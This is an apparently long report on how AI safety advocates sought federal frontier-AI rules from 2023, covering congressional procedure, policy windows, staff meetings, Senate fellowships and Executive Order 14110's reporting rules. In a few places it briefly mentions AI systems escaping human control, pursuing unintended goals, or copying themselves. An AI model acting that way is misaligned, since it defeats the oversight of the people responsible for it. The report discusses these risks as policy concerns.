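# AI safety advocates in Washington: learning the pace of Congress and the White House

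## How federal AI policy is made and why its timing is hard to predict

Since 2023 a few organizations have tried to persuade the United States government to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They think such models could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and they want federal rules in place before that happens. Many of the organizations' founders trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and few had worked in politics before.

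The organizations do this in different ways. Research institutes publish analysis and answer officials' technical questions. Fellowship programs, such as the one run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, pay people with technical knowledge to work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. Lobbying nonprofits ask members of Congress for particular laws, and some provide model legislation, a complete draft bill that a lawmaker can use or adapt. Many of these nonprofits register as 501(c)(4) organizations, a tax status that allows some election work and much more lobbying than charities can do. Protest groups such as PauseAI hold demonstrations and try to change public opinion.

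### The path of a bill

Most bills start with a staffer, an employee of a member or committee of Congress. Staffers take most of the meetings with outside groups and draft most of their employers' positions, so an advocate who asks to meet a senator will usually meet a staffer instead. If the staffer likes the idea and the member agrees, nonpartisan attorneys in the chamber's Legislative Counsel office help put it into legal language. Only a member can introduce a bill, so a proposal without a member's support goes no further.

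After a bill is introduced, it goes to the committee of jurisdiction, the one responsible for its subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. Each committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and its chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup (the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it). The chair therefore largely decides whether a bill advances, and can block one by doing nothing. A hearing is weak evidence of progress, because a committee can approve a bill without one, or hold one and never vote. A markup is stronger evidence, because committees rarely hold one unless they expect to approve the bill. By the time a markup is scheduled, most of the bargaining has probably happened.

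A bill that clears committee joins a list of bills eligible for a vote of the full chamber, and many never leave the list. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come up, and a bill they don't want seldom gets a vote. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments from the floor but requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can have the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, set the terms of debate for the bill, which can then pass by a simple majority.

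Senate leaders have much less control over the schedule than House leaders, because individual senators can do much more to delay a bill. The Senate can pass a measure quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no vote but fails if even one senator objects. A private warning to the majority leader that a senator will object, called a "hold," is often enough to keep the leader from asking for consent. The slower alternative is cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, 60 senators vote in favor, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The Senate may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it. A lone senator therefore can't defeat a popular bill, but can make it take up a week or more of floor time that the leader would rather use for something else.

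Then the other chamber has to pass exactly the same text. It can accept the bill, amend it and send it back, negotiate through a joint conference committee, or take no action. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, recalls that the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package and then died in the House.

Once Congress sends the president a bill, he has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so members try to learn the president's view early. In July 2026, Republican senators were seeking his view on an AI package that no committee had yet marked up. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its two-year term lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

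### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, executive orders are attractive because the president need not wait for Congress to pass a law or for an agency to complete the formal process of writing a rule. An order must rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute grants, and courts can review whether it does.

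The weakness of an executive order is that a later president can generally cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Three presidents in a row reversed the policy on the union rights notices that federal contractors must post, each within about a month of taking office. The Congressional Research Service reports that Bill Clinton undid the previous president's order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

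How long other executive actions last depends on their form, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, which draws on the same research service. No president can repeal a statute alone. An agency that wants to withdraw a formal rule usually has to go through rulemaking again, which can take a year or more.

A request for comment is a much simpler process. An agency publishes a list of questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer. In February 2025, for example, the White House science office gave the public until March 15 to comment on a planned national AI strategy. This is one of the easier ways for a new group with no contacts to give input on policy, but it commits the agency to nothing, and a new administration can ignore the answers without having to revoke anything.

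Voluntary agreements have even less legal force, though they can matter more in practice. Companies promise the government that they will do something, such as let officials test a model before its release. Congress does not have to vote, so officials and companies can settle the terms in days if both want to. Unless the promise is part of a contract or backed by law, the government cannot penalize a company for breaking it, and either side can withdraw.

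Advocates face an awkward choice between executive action and legislation. The executive branch can act this year, but the next president may quickly undo what it does, while a law would last but depends on Congress passing it.

### The calendar

By Duball's count, as of July 21, 2026, the House and Senate planned to be in session together on 33 more days that year. That was fewer than a third of the 109 weekdays from July 21 through December 18, the target adjournment date in the U.S. Senate's *2026 Tentative Schedule*.

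Recesses explain most of the gap. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the House planned to leave on July 27 and return after August 28, and the Senate's break would start and end two weeks later, so the two chambers would go almost seven weeks without a common working day. Both would then be away from October 5 to November 6 for the campaign. The House scheduled 115 days in session for the year, compared with 131 in 2025, when it lost 23 of them to a government shutdown.

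The 33 days could also be cut. ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson canceled votes after telling reporters that the House would work "all the way through September." By September 9, the House had one week left in town before the November elections and the Senate had three, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026). The annual defense bill, the farm bill and the renewal of lapsed surveillance powers all had to wait until after the election.

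They slid into the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. In 2026 the House scheduled five weeks for it, starting November 9, with government funding due to run out on December 11. Members who have lost or are retiring still vote in these weeks, and all members know that any bill they leave unfinished will lapse. If the election has changed which party holds a chamber, every committee there will get a new chair, because chairs come from the majority party. An advocate who has spent two years getting to know one chair may have to start over with another.

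Much of what passes under this pressure is attached to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact every year, such as government funding or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Leaders have to find floor time for these bills, so sponsors who don't expect a separate vote try to add their measures to one of them. Senate rules usually allow amendments on unrelated subjects, while House rules usually require amendments to stay on the bill's subject unless the special terms for a debate waive that requirement. Once a big bill looks likely to pass, sponsors rush to add their measures, and a few leaders and chairs settle much of the final text among themselves, sometimes within days.

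House and Senate leaders can also use the calendar to pressure each other. Federal funding was due to expire on January 30, 2026, and the House planned to leave on January 23. Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025) pointed out that the House could pass its own spending bills and go home. The Senate was due back for the last week of the month, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025), and would then have to accept the House's version or let funding lapse.

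Most of the dates are public a year ahead, but an outsider can't tell from the calendar which measures the leaders will want when a deadline comes, or whether something in the news will have changed their minds by then.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, mainly in health and transportation. He wanted to know why officials take up one problem and not another at a particular moment, and concluded that three "streams" have to meet.

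Officials notice problems when a statistic worsens or a disaster happens. Staffers, academics, budget officials and interest groups develop proposals, revising one another's ideas until they reach something broadly acceptable. Politics shifts with elections, organized pressure and the national mood. Problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. When they come together, they create a policy window, a short period when officials are unusually willing to act on a problem. The political change does not have to be dramatic. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) mentions a newly appointed judge or an argument between the parties.

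Attention can jump to a subject overnight and move on soon after, while a workable proposal for a major change usually takes far longer to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, conclude that somebody may have to produce the solution before officials care about the problem. Successful advocates, in Kingdon's account, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, likewise argues that it is too late to come up with something new once attention has arrived. Preparation guarantees little, though, because most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them.

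The theory's main weakness is that it is very hard to prove wrong. Mucciaroni asks whether anyone can imagine Congress adopting a policy when the political environment was against it. This is difficult because the adoption itself shows that people with power were willing. A theory that fits every outcome can't help an advocate tell whether a window is open at a given moment. Mucciaroni also doubts that the streams are as separate as Kingdon thought. When fuel prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s, farmers and manufacturers who shipped goods by truck joined liberal consumer groups to push for trucking deregulation, so the problem itself changed the politics. The theory also makes a narrower claim, that advocates with a finished proposal should do better when attention arrives than advocates without one. This claim is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

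Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. Birkland tightened the definition in *After Disaster*, a study of the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report his definition in *During Disaster*. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Because possible future harm is enough, a near miss can count, which matters to people who warn of catastrophes that haven't happened.

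The standard example of a disaster that led to legislation is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills, and the accident led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, though the law still took about seventeen months. School shootings are the usual counterexample. They repeatedly draw attention but often change no law, because the subject is bitterly contested and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often work after an event to either widen the issue or contain it.

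The chief weakness of the idea is that nobody can know in advance which event will have this power, which is why Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events tend not to open windows, and that accumulated experience of a problem does so more often. They also warn against taking any new law as proof that a government has learned something, since many such laws just send more money to existing programs.

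### Why technical training is poor preparation

Kingdon's criteria for whether a proposal survives suggest that a sound, clearly explained argument is not enough in Washington, though a researcher who comes there can easily suppose it is. A proposal must be technically feasible, fit the values of the people who already work on the subject, come at a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public, and have a reasonable chance with elected officials. An engineer can speak with authority about technical feasibility, but the other criteria depend on who pays, whose voters will object, and what a particular committee chair wants this year, and very little of that is written down. Cairney and Zahariadis note that established policy communities may also resist newcomers simply for being less experienced.

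Researchers and congressional staffers also work differently. Researchers publish when a result is ready and include the qualifications, while a staffer who covers a dozen subjects may need two paragraphs of amendment text by the next day, from someone who already knows which senator objected to the last version.

Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* describes a similar gap between Silicon Valley and the capital. "Both coasts think that they're in charge," Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Axios. The large AI companies have tried to close the gap by hiring people with political and government experience. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, is a longtime political operative, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, worked at the National Security Council under Obama. That experience doesn't make Congress act, either.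 Lehane said OpenAI was concentrating on the states, where its proposals were more likely to succeed.

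## The first meetings with congressional staff in 2023

Akash Wasil had almost no political experience when he began asking for meetings on Capitol Hill in May 2023. Two months earlier, he had started working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, on projects that included a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had requested comments on AI accountability. He was sketching how the government might license and oversee frontier AI, and he wondered what people in government would think of it.

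Before going to Washington in 2023, an AI safety advocate who posts on the online forum LessWrong as Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. He learned that most people in the field had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several of those he consulted encouraged him to go, and one fairly prominent person told him not to. The trip was his idea, and CAIS approved it. He held about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June and later described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue with hath.

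He got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. In it, he described what CAIS did in a bullet point or two and mentioned the NTIA response. So many people replied that he doubted a mass email would have worked as well for any other subject.

Wasil ranks the jobs in a congressional office, from most to least influential, as chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows. He met mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents, and with a few legislative directors. Rank is only a rough guide to influence, because a member may rely on a fellow who knows the subject.

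In a typical meeting, at the office or over Zoom, Wasil said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his regulatory ideas and took questions. Some staffers asked about extinction, others about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few did. Their concern rarely led them to work on the problem, though. He paraphrased the usual attitude as "I'm glad someone else is thinking about this." About one office in ten was considering writing its own bill or playing a major part in someone else's.

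Afterward he sent everyone the finished NTIA response, adding a personal note for those who had shown the most interest. A minority kept sending him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals with him, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from them. He estimates that about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a good position to help advance a bill. He is cautious about how much the others' friendliness meant, since staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they have wasted their time.

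### What he hadn't brought

Staffers often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was describing, and he didn't. They wanted a short version written like a bill, but he had a response to an agency of more than 20 pages. He didn't print a one-page summary until halfway through the trip. He said that if he did it again, he would bring draft legislation, shorter papers and business cards.

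A commenter who had tried to do AI policy work in Washington in 2018 criticized Wasil's account for never mentioning committees or their chairs. The commenter argued that a small share of members hold most of the power, and that the least powerful members are the easiest to reach because their staff spend their days making visitors feel heard. If that is right, 50 friendly meetings are very weak evidence of whether a bill could advance.

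Wasil replied that committees were extremely important, especially for anyone pushing a particular bill. An AI bill is harder to place than a farm bill because Congress has no AI committee, but he thought an advocate could narrow the likely committees to one to three in each chamber. The bill would then need a sympathetic chair and a committee member willing to make it a priority. Senators had trouble with jurisdiction too. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* gives AI's poor fit with any single committee as a reason for creating a separate process.

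Wasil revised his advice about a year after the dialogue appeared. He no longer saw much use in telling officials that AI mattered for national security, since most had accepted it. He wanted advocates to explain specific dangers, above all misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), and to bring draft language or a memo with a specific request for a specific agency. He also wanted them to explain why Washington's usual answer to a dangerous technology, developing it before rivals do, would not work for AI. He warned that officials would judge any international agreement by what it did for the United States, so appeals to "humanity" would do little to persuade them.

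### How bluntly to speak of extinction

During Wasil's trip, CAIS released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Wasil had helped draft the statement before he left and hadn't expected much of it. He came to think it had done more than 100 times as much good as many of his other projects.

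He began citing the statement in meetings, but he still played down the possibility of humans losing control of AI, listing it among several other risks. He later thought he should have emphasized it more. He wrote that AI safety people in Washington discouraged him and his peers from saying plainly what they believed. He granted that some of them would lose influence by being fully direct, but he thought the pressure had slowed new efforts considerably.

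Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, pointed out in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that policy groups usually hedge their warnings, but people remember the dire scenario from a quick meeting. In his example, AI-assisted bioweapons, some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than the evidence supported. When later studies suggested that the risk at the time was limited, the advocates who had featured it lost credibility.

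JohnofCharleston (2025) writes in *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* that officials are easy to meet and often agree in principle, but are waiting for a crisis before they act. He warns that if an advocate asks for something far outside current politics and doesn't seem to know it, officials will decide the advocate is "not serious" and stop listening, while remaining pleasant.

The best evidence for bluntness comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British legislators, described the first round of briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). The lawmakers were all in the United Kingdom, not in Congress. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish,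 Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked each lawmaker it briefed to support a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence. One in three lawmakers in the first round did, although staffers and members of Parliament had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the statement had more than 100 supporters by February 2026. All 140 briefings were with UK legislators or their teams, and only 14 were with staff alone, so her audience had much more authority to take a position than Wasil's.

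Her method was less blunt than the wording suggests. She found that if an adviser from a small nonprofit says AI could wipe out humanity, the lawmaker asks how, and the adviser has to prove it without much standing. So she first quoted the CAIS statement and gave the lawmaker the list of signatories to read, then explained why these people were worried. After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "what can I do about it?", she began raising possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

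Her results are good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't scare off most legislators who have already agreed to a briefing. They don't show that a milder pitch would have done worse, because ControlAI didn't try one on a comparable group. The statement also asked the British government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation." Asking a government to keep a promise is easier than backing a new law, and American advocates had no such promise to point to.

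lgonza and a co-author (2026) give a more favorable assessment, ranking ControlAI's campaign among the fastest when compared with eight other British campaigns. By May 2026, with about three full-time advisers briefing politicians, it had 125 signatories. Both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest. By their own figures, the campaign had little access to the people who decide policy. Companies and other pro-AI organizations had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with UK ministers over roughly the same period, while ControlAI had about one. In the United States, a ControlAI team equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months.

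Washington's tolerance for blunt talk has grown since 2023. In *Lighthaven East* (2026), JohnofCharleston recalls watching a senator open a press event in 2025 for Nate Soares, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2026 he saw another senator introduce two researchers with similar worries. He still thinks an unusual opinion hurts an advocate less than seeming not to understand what officials can do. That fits García Martínez's experience and suggests that advocates can be frank about the danger as long as they ask for something the listener can do.

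### Whether constituents can move an office

Advocates can also ask voters to contact their representatives. ControlAI offers a tool for this, and its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza and the co-author attribute about five to ten signatures to the emails alone, at best one per thousand emails.

Experiments in American state legislatures found larger effects. In Michigan, researchers randomly chose which legislators would hear from constituents about a bill, and contact raised the chance of support by 12%. A New Hampshire experiment found a 20% increase. But state legislators represent far fewer people than members of Congress, so each message probably counts for more.

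At the federal level, the evidence comes mostly from staffers' reports about themselves. In one survey, 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalized messages could be enough to get an undecided member to consider the writers' request. Staffers have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters. Abernathy's 2015 dissertation on constituent communication tested several factors that might make contact more effective and found mostly null results.

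Staffers seem to agree that a personal message about a specific bill is worth more than a form letter. This was a problem for people worried about extinction from AI in the spring of 2023, because there was no bill they could write about.

### Two computer scientists inside the Senate

A few months after Wasil's trip, the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI experts in Washington through a "rapid response" fellowship. One was Kiri Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes how quickly she was hired: she interviewed on August 15, 2023, got an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30.

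She joined the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Like Wasil, she had never written a bill, but unlike him, she had a senator to choose among her ideas and experienced colleagues to help her turn one into legal text. They developed an idea for a public campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do, modeled on existing financial literacy campaigns.

Wagstaff then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Some offices were busy with another AI topic. One asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and another might co-sponsor it but wouldn't lead. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived. The bill expired when that Congress ended. In May 2025, four senators introduced a new version, merged with a similar bill.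 The new version dropped the national strategy and provided no money. As of July 2025, the Commerce Committee had not acted on it.

Few AI bills are less controversial than one to teach people about AI. This one had full text, sponsors from both parties and an expert working on it from inside the Senate, but it still didn't become law. A license requirement for the industry's most powerful companies would have been much harder to pass.

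Serena Booth, another member of the cohort, advised the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she stresses how much law already applies to AI. She gives the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires a lender to explain why it turned down an applicant. The act doesn't mention AI, but in Booth's view it effectively rules out deep learning systems for such decisions, because lenders can't explain the systems' outputs well enough.

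Booth wanted narrow changes. For example, banks and mortgage lenders increasingly rent AI and cloud computing from technology companies, and five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine those suppliers. She proposed giving the same power to the agency that oversees much of the mortgage market, which lacks it.

Wasil started from the danger and tried to design an institution to match it, while Booth looked for gaps in the statutes and agencies that her committee oversaw. Her approach produces requests that a staffer can act on, though it is hard to see which existing statute could be extended to cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Wagstaff advises researchers to write a one-page brief and deliver it in person if possible. Wasil likewise started carrying a printed page halfway through his trip.

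### Was spring 2023 a missed window?

Some people in AI safety came to believe that their side had wasted a chance to shape policy during these months, because it had neither a concrete proposal nor a political network when officials suddenly wanted both.

Officials took a real interest in AI. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and in a Fox News poll the following April, 76% of respondents said it was very or somewhat important for the government to regulate AI. On May 16, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that Congress should legislate. "It was not business as usual," according to the account in Communications of the ACM. APS News' *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023) described a "frenzy of activity on Capitol Hill," and in June Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that he would develop AI legislation himself.

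Critics were also largely right that advocates were unprepared. A month before the hearing, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), the closest thing the field had to a public agenda. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and sat on Anthropic's board, but the opinions were his own. His list included licenses for developing frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, mandatory safety tests, incident reporting and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the 12 ideas in enough detail to implement it immediately.

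By early 2023 Abi Olvera, working with the research group Rethink Priorities, had gathered 443 other ideas into a database, many of them from private documents. Only approved researchers and practitioners could access it, and most of the ideas were not meant for wide public use.

In the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, someone who had worked at an AI company admitted they had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. They would have wanted "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen how suddenly things would change. Wasil also thought the community should have made better use of Congress's curiosity. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered a fuller proposal, but it was a research paper and appeared in July, after Wasil's meetings were over. The Center for AI Policy, a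 lobbying group founded that year, later wrote a model bill.

It is much less clear that a finished bill would have passed in 2023. The central idea was already in front of Congress. ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023) called a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems the most concrete idea to come out of the May hearing. Altman and senators of both parties supported it. Critics attacked it almost at once. A technology lobbyist called it "baffling," and a think tank analyst called it "seriously flawed." The idea lacked a coalition willing to fight for it. A draft would have helped with the details and perhaps attracted a sponsor, but it wouldn't have removed the opposition.

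Congress was not close to a decision either. Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House, so any bill needed both parties. Senators spent the summer in briefings and the autumn in nine closed forums with outside experts. By then Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was warning, "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs," as quoted in R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023). The forums led to a list of priorities, but that Congress ended without a comprehensive AI law. Wasil's friendly meetings are evidence that members wanted to learn about AI, but not that they were ready to regulate it.

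Leicht objects that advocates pushed too hard. They asked for rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, so the burdens would come immediately and the benefits later, and he argues that this helped create an organized opposition. He would have used the period to build up government bodies with technical expertise, whose advice would influence policymakers at the next opportunity to act. But he concedes that his argument is weaker if, as many of the advocates believed, AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

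With a draft bill and a few contacts on the right committees in 2023, advocates might have found a sponsor a year or more earlier and learned sooner who would oppose them. There is little sign that Congress would have passed a law as a result.

The White House, which didn't need 60 Senate votes, moved faster than Congress. In July it announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* reported that some critics found them too vague. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. A commenter on the essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* objected to the idea that the government's actions that year "just happen," and credited much of the work to people in and around AI safety. If the commenter is right, advocates were better connected in 2023 than the missed-window story suggests,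 but mainly in the executive branch.

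## The 2023 executive order and the attempt to put its safety institute into law

By autumn 2023, many AI safety advocates assumed that Congress would do nothing significant about frontier AI soon. Those who thought time was running out looked to the White House, which could act in months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring safety information from the developers of the most capable models. By comparison, Wagstaff needed eleven months to get an uncontroversial bill on AI education introduced.

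### What the order required

The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a general-purpose model powerful enough to threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023).

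Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from attackers. They had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever their own tests found about biological weapons, attacks on software, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

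Commerce could decide which models to cover. Until it did, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed at which it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks.

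The order didn't require companies to get a license, though. Its reporting rules didn't require them to run any tests, and a company could report bad results and still release the model. Muehlhauser's list of policy ideas from April 2023 went much further.

### RAND's part in the drafting

The RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute with long ties to the Defense Department, had the best-documented outside influence on the order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that in October 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action that the White House would probably take the following week.

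RAND and Politico gave different accounts of how much of the order RAND had written. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Both accounts appear in a September 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the committee that published it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is openly hostile, and Cruz spends much of it accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

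Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before Biden signed the order, and Cruz found all six in it. The timing is his strongest point, although Alstott might have been endorsing ideas he knew the White House already favored. Taken with Matheny's own remark, the overlap makes it likely that RAND had considerable influence.

RAND's funding drew as much attention as its drafting. By Cruz's figures, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on emerging technology. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, $5.5 million went to a technology policy training program and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million, given in October. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit. Muehlhauser,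 who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the October gift. It probably came too late to pay for work on the executive order, which Biden signed that month, but the earlier gift could have paid for such work.

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, so Cruz was wrong to call it the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. But it had ties to both companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny was one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic.

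Criticism also came from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the Biden White House of an "open-door policy" toward think tanks linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Jacobin objected that these think tanks had used their access to promote an arms race with China, while Cruz objected that they had helped the government control speech and protect established AI companies. The two critics agreed on little except that a small, well-funded network had unusual access.

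### The fellows

The same network had also been paying for staff. Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship with a first class of 15 people working on AI or biosecurity. The program later became the independent Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, then spend a year or two at an agency, congressional office or think tank that agrees to take them. In 2023 most earned a base salary of $105,000.

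In October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized where they worked. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on the two congressional committees most likely to handle an AI bill.

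Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. The arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies. Lazzaro described the influence as covert, although Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first fellows. Still, a lobbyist meeting a Senate staffer wouldn't necessarily know who paid the staffer's salary.

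Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the program independently from the beginning, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that the fellows and their host offices chose what to work on. He also said Horizon would refuse money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to get a particular policy, and that it was raising funds from other donors. He added that people who had worked at AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them. Open Philanthropy said its first gift to RAND, which also paid for policy training, was meant to help produce information that policymakers needed for "wise decisions."

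These answers address instructions from the donor, which nobody had shown to exist, more than the selection of fellows. A funder doesn't have to tell fellows what to think if the people who apply already share its concerns. But senators pick their own fellows and can ignore them. Young and Rounds both later backed a bill to make the government's AI safety institute permanent. The fellows may have influenced them, or the two senators may have wanted fellows because they already cared about AI, and the public record doesn't show which.

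The scrutiny led to few visible changes. By 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, the Washington Examiner found, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. Horizon repeated that its fellows covered the political spectrum, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist donors had paid for, Fortune (2025) reported. The program continued, and in the summer of 2026 Horizon was taking applications for placements starting in 2027.

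### A safety institute without a statute

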